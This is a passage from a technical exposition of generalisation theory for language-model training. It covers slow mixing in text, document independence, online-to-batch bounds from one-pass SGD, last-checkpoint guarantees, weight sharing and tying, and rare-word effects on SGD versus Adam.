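for constants $C$ and $\alpha > 1$. The condition holds for every class of functions if the inputs come from a finite Markov chain that can reach every state and has no fixed period. For infinitely many possible inputs, it restricts the class.

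Ziemann and colleagues later removed the assumption that the class contains $f_*$, using blocks in a different way. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a block's total, which grows with the block length $k$. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. If $v$ is the variance of a block's total divided by $k$, the average of $n$ errors with mean zero and size at most 1 is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

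$$2\sqrt{\frac{v\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{4k\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

If the data inside the blocks are uncorrelated, $v$ is the variance of a single error, and the block length appears only in the second term. For a million data points, blocks of 100 and $v = 0.25$, the sum is 0.0021 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 10,000 block averages of an error rate, gives 0.012.

This is consistent with the lower bound of Bresler and colleagues. If a chain repeats the same error throughout a block, $v$ is $k$ times as large as for uncorrelated errors, and the full loss of effective sample size returns. The main term therefore depends on how correlated the errors are, and this correlation can be small even if the inputs mix slowly.

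Next-token prediction resembles the favourable case in one respect, because the difference between the token that occurs and the true next-token probabilities has mean zero given the context, however strongly the contexts depend on each other. But both theorems concern the squared loss and a model with the lowest possible training error. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, and SGD need not find such a model. A practical model class also does not contain the true distribution of text.

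### Does text mix?

Theorems for Markov models of text usually assume a finite mixing time, but measurements of real text suggest that the dependence between symbols weakens slowly with distance. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), the mutual information between two symbols falls from about 2 bits for neighbours to 0.1–0.5 bits at a distance of 512. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) reports that for part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", a power law describes the decay better than an exponential.

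Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the information between pairs of characters in C4, a large collection of web pages. The information fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters, and the small remainder decayed like $d^{-0.12}$ with the distance $d$, out to thousands of characters. At this rate, the distance must grow about 320-fold to halve the information. In English Wikipedia, the information was smaller and showed signs of decaying faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

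Mutual information between pairs of positions can be misleading, because mixing concerns the entire past and the entire future. Two random bits and their sum modulo 2 are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, constructed two families of Gaussian sequences in which the information between pairs decays in the same way, but the information between the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of the length in one family and only logarithmically in the other. They also estimated the information between the two halves of real texts by comparing how well a language model predicts the second half with and without the first. This estimate grew as a power of the length over thousands of tokens for old books and Wikipedia articles.

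*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended these measurements to documents of about 131,000 tokens, using 500 books, 500 scientific documents and four language models. The information between neighbouring windows of $C$ bytes grew like $C^{0.60}$ to $C^{0.66}$ for books and $C^{0.56}$ to $C^{0.63}$ for scientific documents, with no plateau over three orders of magnitude. Shared vocabulary does not fully explain the result, because shuffling chunks of the earlier text reduced the information even though the words in each chunk were intact and the chunk next to the predicted text stayed in place.

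A short calculation connects this growth to mixing. Split the later window of $C$ symbols after its first $k$. With an alphabet of $V$ symbols, the first part contains at most $k\ln V$ nats. The second part is at least $k$ symbols away from the earlier window, so knowledge of that window changes its distribution by at most $\beta(k)$ on average. This can reduce its entropy by at most about $\beta(k)\,C\ln V$. The information between the windows is therefore at most

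$$\big(k + \beta(k)\,C\big)\ln V + \ln 2.$$

Exponential mixing would allow only logarithmic growth in $C$. If $\beta(k)$ falls like $k^{-r}$, the best choice of $k$ gives growth of at most $C^{1/(r+1)}$, so an exponent of 0.6 requires $r \le \tfrac23$. Even the lowest measured exponent, 0.56, requires $r$ below 0.8, but Mohri and Rostamizadeh's theorems for algebraic mixing require $r > 1$. Some results allow slower mixing. Yu's rate for classes of fixed VC dimension is $n^{-r/(1+r)}$, which is $n^{-0.4}$ for $r = \tfrac23$, and Ziemann and Tu cover some chains that mix more slowly than $1/k$.

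Slow mixing would greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose that a trillion tokens form a single stream with $\beta(k) = k^{-2/3}$. The gaps must be about 170 million tokens long to keep the error that blocking introduces below one percentage point. If the kept blocks are the same length, the stream provides only about 3,000 nearly independent blocks.

These conclusions extrapolate a power law beyond the lengths at which anyone has measured it. The estimates also depend on language models' prediction gains, which neither equal the information exactly nor are guaranteed to bound it. Other kinds of text behave differently. Lufkin and colleagues found no single power law in computer code or formal mathematical proofs, and Scheibner and colleagues found that the benefit of additional context levels off in poetry. Still, the measurements of long prose do not support a mixing time of a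 few thousand tokens.

### Treating documents as independent

The usual workaround is to treat whole documents as independent examples and assume nothing about mixing within each one, as in the fresh-document bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The exchange argument then works again, because the other documents don't depend on the one being replaced.

Treating each book as one example makes the sample much smaller. A billion tokens of books with 131,000 tokens each give only about 7,600 examples. For one fixed model with a maximum loss of 15.4 nats, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% margin of 0.24 nats. Bernstein's inequality can give a smaller margin when the loss varies little between books. If the average loss per book has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the risk exceeds the measured loss by at most about 0.03 nats, with 95% confidence.

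Having fewer independent examples matters more when training has chosen the model. C4 comes from more than 365 million web documents. If each document counts as one example, the code-length bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 nat only if the whole model can be described in at most about 4.4 million bits, or roughly half a megabyte. If each document counted as 500 independent examples, the description could be 500 times as long.

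The assumption that documents are independent fails when web pages contain news stories, licences and product descriptions copied from other pages, often with small changes. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 10,000 copies of one licence, and the other documents are independent. The copies make up only 1% of the corpus, but applying Hoeffding's inequality requires counting them as a single example with a weight of 0.01. The effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then about 9,900 instead of a million.

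Near-duplicates also affect held-out data. If a copy of a test document is in the training set, a model can do well on the test document by memorising the copy, and the test loss will underestimate the risk on documents without copies. Removing near-duplicates before splitting the data reduces this problem, but the guarantee then applies to a different source. Popular passages are more common in ordinary web text, on which people may use the model, than in the cleaned corpus.

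Some dependence remains even without copied text. Two reports of the same football match share names and a score, and pages from one website share a style. Treating each website as a single example would reduce the sample size again. The bound would then apply to pages from a new website, whereas a bound that treats pages as independent can at best apply to new pages from the same mixture of sites.

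## One pass through the data

Most language-model training uses each piece of text only once. Before each update, SGD computes the loss on a new batch to get its gradient. The weights do not yet depend on that batch, so it serves as a small test set. The training log therefore contains an estimate of risk from unseen data. A short theorem bounds the error of this estimate for networks of any size, and the version for tokens needs no assumption about mixing.

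### The online-to-batch bound

Number the training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in the order of training, and let $w_t$ be the *checkpoint* just before the update on $z_t$. Assume that the loss lies between 0 and $B$, and consider the difference

$$D_t = R(w_t) - \ell(w_t; z_t).$$

Given the first $t-1$ examples, $w_t$ is fixed and $z_t$ is a fresh draw, so $D_t$ has mean zero. The running sum of the $D_t$ is therefore a *martingale*, which means that each increment has mean zero given everything seen before it. The increments need not be independent, but they tend to cancel as independent ones would.

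The *Azuma–Hoeffding inequality* says how well they cancel. Given the past, $D_t$ lies in an interval of length $B$, and a lemma of Hoeffding then gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D_t} \mid \text{past}] \le e^{\lambda^2B^2/8}$ for every $\lambda > 0$. We apply this to the last term of the sum, then to the one before it, and so on down to the first. By Markov's inequality,

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{t=1}^n D_t \ge n\varepsilon\Big] \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\, e^{n\lambda^2B^2/8} = e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2} \quad\text{for } \lambda = 4\varepsilon/B^2.$$

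Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n R(w_t) \le \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(w_t; z_t) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the *online-to-batch conversion* of Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*. An *online* learner must predict each answer before seeing it, and the conversion turns its record on these predictions into a guarantee about new data. The paper's margin is twice as large because it uses only the fact that $|D_t| \le B$.

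The margin is the same as for a single model fixed in advance. The checkpoints may depend on earlier examples in any way, so the proof doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, smoothness or stability. It covers Adam, momentum and clipped gradients as well as plain SGD. It also works with batches, because each batch is scored using weights computed before training on any of its examples.

### Tokens and documents

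For a language model we can take $B = 15.4$ nats, the maximum loss for smoothed predictions with a vocabulary of 50,000. We can still train on the ordinary loss, as long as we also log the smoothed loss.

First, let every token be an example. Tokens depend on one another, so we replace $R(w_t)$ by the expected loss on the next token given everything the algorithm has read so far. The difference $D_t$ then has mean zero by definition, however strong the dependence is. For a billion tokens and 95% confidence, the margin is

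$$15.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times10^9}} \approx 0.0006 \text{ nats}.$$

The bound applies to the average conditional risk of the checkpoints. This average resembles the token-wise risk, except that a different checkpoint predicts each token, so it does not measure how well any one checkpoint would predict the rest of the text.

If each document is one example, with its loss averaged over its tokens, and the documents are independent, then $R(w_t)$ is the risk of checkpoint $w_t$ on a fresh document. With 100 million documents, the average of this risk over the checkpoints exceeds the average loss in the log by at most 0.0019 nats. A held-out set of ten thousand documents gave a margin of 0.21 nats for one model, about a hundred times as large. The bound requires the model to score each document in full before training on any part of it. It also requires the log to average over documents,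 because averaging over all tokens gives long documents too much weight.

### Which model the bound covers

People who train a language model want to use the last checkpoint, but the theorem bounds only the average risk over all checkpoints. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and the final update raises the risk from 2.5 nats to 15.4. The average rises by only 0.00013 nats, far less than the margin in the bound, so the bound does not rule out such a jump.

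The bound holds for a randomly drawn checkpoint on average over the draw. Early checkpoints can be excluded, because the argument works for any stretch of the run chosen in advance. For the last 1% of the 100 million documents, the margin is 0.019 nats. The step size is usually small during that stretch and the checkpoints probably differ little, but using this to extend the bound to the final weights would require a useful Lipschitz constant.

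One can also combine the checkpoints by averaging the *probabilities* they predict. Because $-\ln p$ is convex in $p$, the resulting model has a risk no higher than the checkpoints' average risk. This holds for any network, but every prediction requires running thousands of checkpoints. Averaging the *weights* gives a single network, but the same proof then requires a loss that is convex in the weights. In the two-weight model with score $ab$, which lacks this convexity, two settings that predict almost perfectly can average to one that is no better than a coin flip.

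Weight averaging is a practical technique for language models, and theorists have analysed it in simpler settings. For convex losses, *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) proves that the averaged weights achieve the usual SGD rate when the update is modified to suit averaging. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) studies averaging in language-model pretraining, but its theory is for linear regression on Gaussian data. Neither result bounds the risk of an averaged transformer.

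Without convexity, at least one checkpoint still has a risk no higher than the average across checkpoints, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show how to find a good one. They score each checkpoint on the examples not yet used in training at that point, add a penalty that grows as fewer examples remain, and pick the checkpoint with the lowest total. In *Improved risk tail bounds for on-line algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2005) strengthened the guarantee for a model selected from the run. For one checkpoint with a million documents remaining, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.019 nats, or 0.034 for the best of 1,000 such checkpoints. These are ordinary test-set bounds, but they need extra computation because the training log records each example's loss only under the weights at that step. The last checkpoint can't be scored this way because no examples remain.

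### The last checkpoint in convex problems

In a single pass over independent examples, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk, so SGD convergence theorems apply directly to the population risk. For convex losses, theorists know how much worse the last checkpoint can be.

With the standard step sizes of order $1/\sqrt t$, the average of the weights after $T$ steps has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt T$, while the last checkpoint's excess risk is of order $\ln T/\sqrt T$ in the worst case. Jain and colleagues removed the logarithm in 2019 with a schedule that depends on $T$, and conjectured that no schedule could do so unless $T$ was fixed in advance. *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2026) proves the conjecture. It shows that the best rate that holds at every stopping time is $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, and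 gives step sizes that attain it. If the region of allowed weights has diameter $D$ and $DL = 1$, the new guarantee after a million steps is 0.012, compared with 0.032 from the earlier analysis.

If training stops right after a large step, that step may have carried the weights past the minimum, but if all the steps are small, the weights may never get there. When the length of the run is known in advance, the schedule can use large steps first and shrink them just before the end.

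Language-model schedules do the same. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports that convex theory matches the behaviour of schedules in large-model training, even though a transformer's loss is not convex. This makes a disastrous last checkpoint less plausible, but the match is empirical and provides no guarantee.

### Measured and predicted loss

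The online-to-batch bound depends on the average loss during training, which is unknown before the run. If the model learns nothing, that loss is 10.8 nats, and the bound correctly gives a risk of about 10.8 nats. To predict a low risk, we need a separate reason to expect the training loss to be low.

Convex losses provide one. Let $w^*$ be any fixed weights at distance at most $D$ from all the checkpoints. A step of size $\eta$ changes the squared distance to $w^*$ as follows:

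$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\big(\ell(w_t;z_t)-\ell(w^*;z_t)\big) + \eta^2L^2.$$

The *regret* is the total loss of the checkpoints minus that of $w^*$ on the same examples. Summing over the pass, we find that it is at most $D^2/(2\eta) + \eta L^2n/2$, or $DL\sqrt n$ for the best step size. Dividing by $n$, we get an expected excess risk of at most $DL/\sqrt n$ for the averaged weights, which is 0.045 for $D = 10$, $L = 1$ and 50,000 examples. The stability argument of Hardt and colleagues gave a bound $\sqrt3$ times as large after one pass and applied only to a smooth loss. For a transformer, the first inequality fails because the loss is not convex in the weights.

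This analysis does not involve the training risk of the finished model, which differs from the average in the log. The log records the loss on each example before the model has trained on it, whereas the training risk is the average loss over all examples with the final weights. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs convex problems where the training risk is, unexpectedly, much higher than the population risk. With steps of order $1/\sqrt n$, the excess risk on new data is of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the training risk and its distance from the population risk both stay above a positive constant however large $n$ is.

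In this construction, each example is a long string of bits, nearly all zero, and the loss penalises weight on coordinates where the string has a one. Another part of the loss records which coordinates have been one in every example so far and makes SGD put weight on one of them. Later examples almost always have a zero there, so they do not correct the step. The final weights therefore lie on coordinates where training strings have ones but new strings rarely do.

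The original construction needs a number of weights exponential in $n$. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) reduced this to roughly $n$ in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. The stability bounds for losses with kinks are therefore vacuous at least partly because the gap itself can be large. Any argument that bounds the risk by showing that the gap is small must fail on these problems, while the one-pass argument still works.

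### Second passes, copies and shuffled chunks

The martingale argument is useful only for the first pass. If the second pass uses the same order, the text already read determines the next token, so the token's conditional risk equals its observed loss and every $D_t$ is zero. The token theorem still holds, but it now concerns only the training text. For documents, the proof fails on the second pass because $w_t$ already depends on $z_t$.

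Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that the risk itself can deteriorate just as abruptly. For convex losses with kinks, they prove that the worst-case excess risk at the end of the second pass and later is of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt T,$$

where $T$ counts the steps of all passes. A step size of order $1/\sqrt n$ is optimal for one pass, but after two passes it can leave a constant excess risk. The first pass lets the weights memorise the training set, and the gradients of the second can then lead them to a solution that fits only that set. Smaller steps help: with $\eta$ of order $T^{-3/4}$ the rate is $T^{-1/4}$, still much slower than $1/\sqrt n$ for a few passes.

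A few passes over the same text train a language model nearly as well as fresh text would, which is far better than this worst case. A proof of this would have to use some property that the worst-case problems lack.

Copies within a single pass have a similar but milder effect. Suppose 1% of the documents are copies of earlier ones, the model has a loss of 0.1 nats on the copies and 2.5 nats on everything else, and new documents would not be copies. The logged average is then 0.024 nats below the loss on new documents, about twelve times the margin for 100 million documents. The bound still holds if the source itself produces a popular licence in 1% of independent draws, because new documents will contain the licence just as often.

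Shuffling independent examples changes nothing, as Koren and colleagues note, but it matters when the examples are chunks of the same document. If a data pipeline cuts a novel of 131,072 tokens into 64 chunks and scatters them through the corpus, then by the time the model reaches one of the chunks, it has on average trained on about half of the others, perhaps including the chunk's neighbours. Its loss on the chunk can be lower than on a new novel because it has already been trained on text with the same characters' names and style.

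The token version of the theorem still holds after shuffling, but its meaning changes because the conditional risk depends on everything the model has read so far, which can include later parts of the same text. If the model has already read a novel's final chapter, the words "the murderer was" have one nearly certain continuation given everything read so far, but may have five given only the preceding page. The average conditional risk can therefore be well below the expected loss of the same checkpoints on next tokens redrawn from their context alone.

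Keeping all chunks of a document in one batch restores the document bound. If the documents have equal lengths, another option is to count only the loss on the first chunk drawn from each document. The weights have not yet been trained on that document, and the chunk is a random part of it, so the average of these losses estimates the checkpoints' risk on random chunks of new documents.

### New text from a single stream

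Sometimes the data is one long stream rather than a set of independent documents, and we want to know how well a checkpoint would do on a new stream from the same source. The conditional risk does not measure this. *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2011) gives an example using a sequence of numbers $\pm1$. Each number repeats the previous one with probability $1-p$ and is otherwise drawn at random. The learner picks $w$ between $-1$ and $1$ and has loss $w\cdot x_t$. If it always sets $w = -x_{t-1}$, its average loss is about $-(1-p)$, or $-0.99$ for $p = 0.01$. But every fixed $w$ has zero risk on a new sequence, because both values are equally common in the long run.

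The learner in this example does well only by updating as the data arrive, and it loses this advantage if it is frozen at any checkpoint. A language model that adapts to the current topic during training could benefit in the same way.

Agarwal and Duchi repair the argument with two assumptions. The data must mix, so that an example $k$ steps ahead is almost a fresh test for today's checkpoint. The checkpoints must also move slowly, so that today's checkpoint has nearly the same loss on that example as the one that will actually face it. For convex losses, let $\kappa_t$ bound the distance between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the averaged weights $\bar w$ satisfy

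$$R(\bar w)-R(w^*) \le \frac{\text{regret}}{n} + \frac{(k-1)L}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n\kappa_t + 2DL\sqrt{\frac{2k}{n}\ln\frac k\delta} + 2\varphi(k)DL + \frac{2(k-1)DL}{n}.$$

For independent data, $k = 1$ and $\varphi(1) = 0$, and the bound reduces to the ordinary conversion, up to constants. With a billion examples, $DL = 1$, $\kappa_t = D/\sqrt t$ and $\varphi(k) = 2^{-k/1000}$, the best $k$ is about 4,450, and the terms after the regret add up to about 0.39. Most of this comes from the movement of the checkpoints. Excluding the first few test points after the training stream also gives a bound on the continuation risk.

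A newer approach covers the final model of any algorithm, with no need for a convex loss. It invents an online learner that exists only in the proof. In round $t$ the imaginary learner chooses a distribution $P_t$ over weights, and the cost of a distribution $P$ is $c_t(P) = \ell(P; z_t) - R(P)$, averaged over weights drawn from $P$. If $P$ is the output of the real training algorithm, then

$$R(P)-\hat R_S(P) = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(c_t(P_t)-c_t(P)\big) - \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n c_t(P_t).$$

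The first sum is the imaginary learner's regret against the real model. For independent data, the second sum is a martingale because $P_t$ depends only on earlier examples. A standard online method keeps the average regret below about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_1)/n}$ for losses between 0 and 1, where $P_1$ is the method's starting distribution. The result is essentially a PAC-Bayes bound. It covers the final model, but it again includes the divergence, which is hard to keep small because a large network is difficult to describe briefly.

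When the data are dependent, the second sum is no longer a martingale, so Abélès and colleagues delay each example by $d$ steps. The second sum then contributes at most $\rho_d + \sqrt{2d\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, where $\rho_d$ is the mixing coefficient of the loss, but the regret grows as if there were only $n/d$ examples. With a billion examples, $\rho_d = e^{-d/1000}$ and a delay of 20,700, the second sum contributes only 0.011. However, keeping the regret term below 0.1 requires a divergence of at most about 240 nats, compared with five million for independent data.

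Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (*Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, 2024) avoid the delay by requiring the imaginary learner to change slowly and the loss to be Lipschitz. They argue that their bound is better when the divergence is large, because mixing adds to the divergence term instead of multiplying it. Abélès and colleagues consider these assumptions strong and their own bounds strictly tighter. The Lipschitz assumption is the harder of the two to accept for a transformer, because the Lipschitz constant can be enormous.

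Abélès and colleagues also allow the loss to depend on the whole past, as it does for a sequence model, if the influence of old data fades. A model with a fixed context window meets this condition because tokens outside the window do not affect the loss. Long-range dependence in the text itself remains a problem.

### One guarantee for every model in a class

Another way to reach the final model is to require the martingale bound to hold for all models at once. The ordinary Rademacher complexity is unsuitable for this, because it fixes the inputs before flipping the coins, whereas in a stream the next input may depend on what came before. Rakhlin and colleagues therefore developed *sequential Rademacher complexity* in 2010, a history that *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) recounts. It lets an adversary choose each input after seeing the earlier coin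 flips:

$$\mathfrak S_n(\mathcal H) = \frac1n\,\sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t\,h\big(x_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

*Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) shows that the complexity of the losses bounds the largest expected difference, over the whole class, between the average conditional expectation of the loss and the average observed loss. This holds for any dependent sequence, even one that does not mix. For a language model that reads its text in order, the result would bound the token-wise risk of the final weights.

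The adversary can make the complexity much larger. Consider the rules on the interval from 0 to 1 that output $+1$ at or above a threshold and $-1$ below it. For 10,000 fixed points, their ordinary complexity is about 0.016. Now suppose an adversary starts at $\tfrac12$, moves to $\tfrac14$ after a $+1$ or to $\tfrac34$ after a $-1$, and keeps halving the interval. Some threshold always matches every flip, so the sequential complexity is 1 for every $n$. Linear models with bounded weights and inputs still have the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. A large network doesn't, because the adversary can also ignore the flips and use fixed inputs, on which networks that fit random labels already have an ordinary complexity close to 1.

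## Shared embeddings and shared weights

Every neural network applies the same weights to all its training examples, and a language model also applies them at every position within a text. Its embedding matrix is trained very unevenly because some words are thousands of times more common than others. In many models, the same matrix is also used to score candidates for the next token. Theorists have studied these features separately, so their combined effect on a generalisation bound for SGD has to be inferred from separate results.

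### One weight at many positions

Suppose a weight $w$ acts at $k$ positions. We can picture $k$ separate copies that always stay equal. If $F(w_1,\dots,w_k)$ is the loss with separate copies, the loss with the shared weight is $f(w) = F(w,\dots,w)$, and the chain rule gives

$$f'(w) = \sum_{i=1}^k \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}, \qquad f''(w) = \sum_{i=1}^k\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

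Moving $w$ by a small amount moves each of the $k$ copies by that amount, so the combined vector of copies moves $\sqrt k$ times as far as $w$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ can therefore be up to $\sqrt k$ times that of $F$, and the smoothness constant up to $k$ times. For 1,000 positions, these factors are about 32 and 1,000.

The factors cancel exactly if each prediction uses the weight only once and the loss averages over the predictions, because each of the $k$ copies then affects only $1/k$ of the loss. Sharing weights across training examples is therefore not a problem, but using the same weight many times in a single prediction is.

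The simplest recurrent network multiplies its state by $w$ at each of $T$ positions, so an input $x$ at the start becomes $h = w^Tx$ at the end. The derivative of $h$ with respect to $w$ is $Tw^{T-1}x$. For $T = 100$ and $x = 1$, it is about 1.25 million at $w = 1.1$ and 0.003 at $w = 0.9$. Most of the large value comes from the long product. If each position had its own weight, also equal to 1.1, the derivative with respect to any one of them would still be about 12,500. Sharing the weight adds 100 of these derivatives together.

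A Lipschitz constant that covers both weights must be at least 1.25 million, so it is useless for the network with $w = 0.9$. Restricting the weight to $|w| \le 0.9$ gives a small constant, but then the first input contributes at most $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$ of its size to the final state. A uniform bound of this kind is therefore useful only for networks that retain very little of their early inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by analysing typical states near a random initialisation instead of the worst case.

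In a transformer, the long product is taken over layers, which usually have separate weights, rather than over positions. An attention layer computes $\sum_s a_s V x_s$, where the attention weights $a_s$ add up to 1, $x_s$ is the vector at position $s$, and $V$ is the same matrix at every position. If the attention weights are held fixed, the derivative with respect to $V$ depends only on the weighted average $\sum_s a_s x_s$, which is no longer than the longest $x_s$. Reusing $V$ at a thousand positions therefore does not add a factor of a thousand to the bound on this derivative.

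Reuse also changes the effective step size. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on a weight shared by $k$ copies moves every copy by $k\eta$ times their average gradient. If every weight were used equally often, we could divide the step size by $k$. In an embedding matrix, however, the row for the most common word may be used 88 times in a context of 1,000 tokens, while most rows are not used at all.

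### Input and output vectors in one product

The two-weight model with score $ab$ already showed that the loss is not convex when trained weights multiply each other, as input and output embeddings do. To see what tying adds, take a one-dimensional input embedding $u$, a one-dimensional output embedding $v$ and the loss $(uv-1)^2/2$, whose matrix of second derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 2uv-1\\ 2uv-1 & u^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

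At $u = v = 0$ the Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$, and the loss curves downwards along the line $u = v$, which is the direction of the eigenvalue $-1$. If we tie the embeddings by setting $u = v$, the loss becomes $(u^2-1)^2/2$, and its second derivative at zero is $-2$. This is twice the eigenvalue along that line, which matches the factor $k$ from above with $k = 2$.

Near zero, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance between two runs by up to $1+\eta$ with separate embeddings and up to $1+2\eta$ with tied ones. These are the expansion factors in the stability analysis. At these maximum rates, with $\eta = 0.1$, a difference of 0.0001 grows a thousandfold in about 73 steps with separate embeddings and about 38 with tied ones.

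The distance between the weights can exaggerate the difference between the models. If two training runs with tied weights start on opposite sides of zero, one ends at $u = 1$ and the other at $u = -1$. The weights are 2 apart, but both models make the same prediction because $u^2 = 1$ in each. In a stability proof that tracks only the distance between weights, this counts as a large instability.

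Tying also restricts what the model can express. If there are no layers between the two uses of the table, "York" after "New" gets the same score as "New" after "York", because the inner product is symmetric. The layers in between have to break this symmetry. In the log-bilinear language model that Kong and colleagues generalise, an affine map does this by turning the context embeddings into a vector, which the model compares with the candidate's embedding from the same table.

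An output table that is separate from the input table has a symmetry, because adding the same vector to all its rows shifts every score equally and the softmax cancels the shift. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) proves that SGD keeps the average row exactly constant, since the gradients with respect to the scores sum to zero over the vocabulary. Adam does not keep it constant, and in a small experiment with 512 classes, the average row moved by 0.66 under Adam and by less than $10^{-16}$ under SGD.

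If the output embedding table is separate from the input table and has no weight decay, this drift doesn't change any predictions, but it increases the distance from the initial weights. Norm-based and PAC-Bayes bounds grow with that distance unless we first subtract the average row. If the tables are tied, the drift also shifts every input embedding, so it can change the predictions and we cannot simply subtract it.

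### Common and rare words

Under *Zipf's law*, a good approximation for natural language, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. A million-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 words would contain the most common word about 88,000 times and the rarest about twice. About 98% of the vocabulary would occur fewer than 100 times, but these rarer words would make up about 35% of the text, so a model's performance on them matters.

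A single sample size for all weights is therefore misleading. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the rows for words that occur fewer than 100 times contain about 38 million weights, and the million tokens include only a few relevant examples for each row. Even for a model fixed in advance, 100 independent occurrences of a word would determine the average loss on that word only to within about 2.1 nats, at 95% confidence and with a maximum loss of 15.4 nats.

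If we draw the million tokens independently, about 6,000 words occur exactly once. In a separate input table, the row for such a word affects predictions only in the one context that contains it. Training can adjust all 768 numbers in that row to fit the tokens that follow, and so memorise part of one document, without changing any other prediction on the training text.

As with the memorised serial numbers, uniform stability includes the full effect of this memorisation, but the average effect is much smaller. The words that occur once in the training text make up 0.6% of it and about 1.5% of new text. Their share is higher in new text because even the rarest word is expected to occur 1.75 times in a million tokens. If memorisation raised the loss on the token after each of these words by 5 nats, the risk would increase by about 0.08 nats per token.

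More data helps individual words, since even the rarest of the 50,000 would occur about 1.75 million times in a trillion tokens. But a person's name or a fact can be rare even if it is made of common tokens. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) suggests that whole sentences and the hidden rules needed to understand a paragraph may have similarly uneven frequencies. If so, the same imbalance would affect weights in the middle layers, where the number of relevant examples can't be worked out from word counts.

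### Why most language models use Adam

Uneven frequencies also affect how fast SGD learns. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight $w_k$ per word, a loss of $w_k^2/2$ for each, and an average weighted by the word frequencies $\pi_k$. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent has reduced the weight to

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

A step size much above $1/\pi_1$ makes the weight of the commonest word unstable. At $\eta = 1/\pi_1$ that word is learned in one step, but under Zipf's law the error for the word of rank $k$ shrinks only by a factor of $1 - 1/k$ per step:

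| Rank of the word | Occurrences in a million tokens | Steps needed to halve its error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,800 | 7 |
| 100 | 880 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 693 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 6,931 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 34,657 |

Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so $\pi_k$ has no effect on its steps. Kunstner and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear softmax classifier in which each class has its own input. In continuous time, gradient descent reduces the loss of class $k$ like $1/(\pi_kt)$, so a class a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Sign descent reduces the loss exponentially, at the same speed for every class. Kunstner and colleagues call the setting oversimplified, partly because one very large gradient step would solve it.

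Their experiments showed the same pattern in real networks. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them, and the validation loss behaved similarly. They also added about 10,000 artificial classes with five images each to the MNIST digits. Full-batch gradient descent then made almost no progress on the half of the data in the rare classes, so random sampling was not the cause of the slow progress.

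Later work showed that plain SGD can nevertheless train language models if the batches are small. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that SGD with momentum matched Adam at small batch sizes, and could outperform it, in models with up to a billion weights. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) used SGD without momentum to train a model with 1.3 billion weights on one sequence per step. SGD performed on par with a standard Adam baseline, although they had not tuned the baseline's step size. When they tuned both methods on a model with 124 million weights, SGD was slightly worse.

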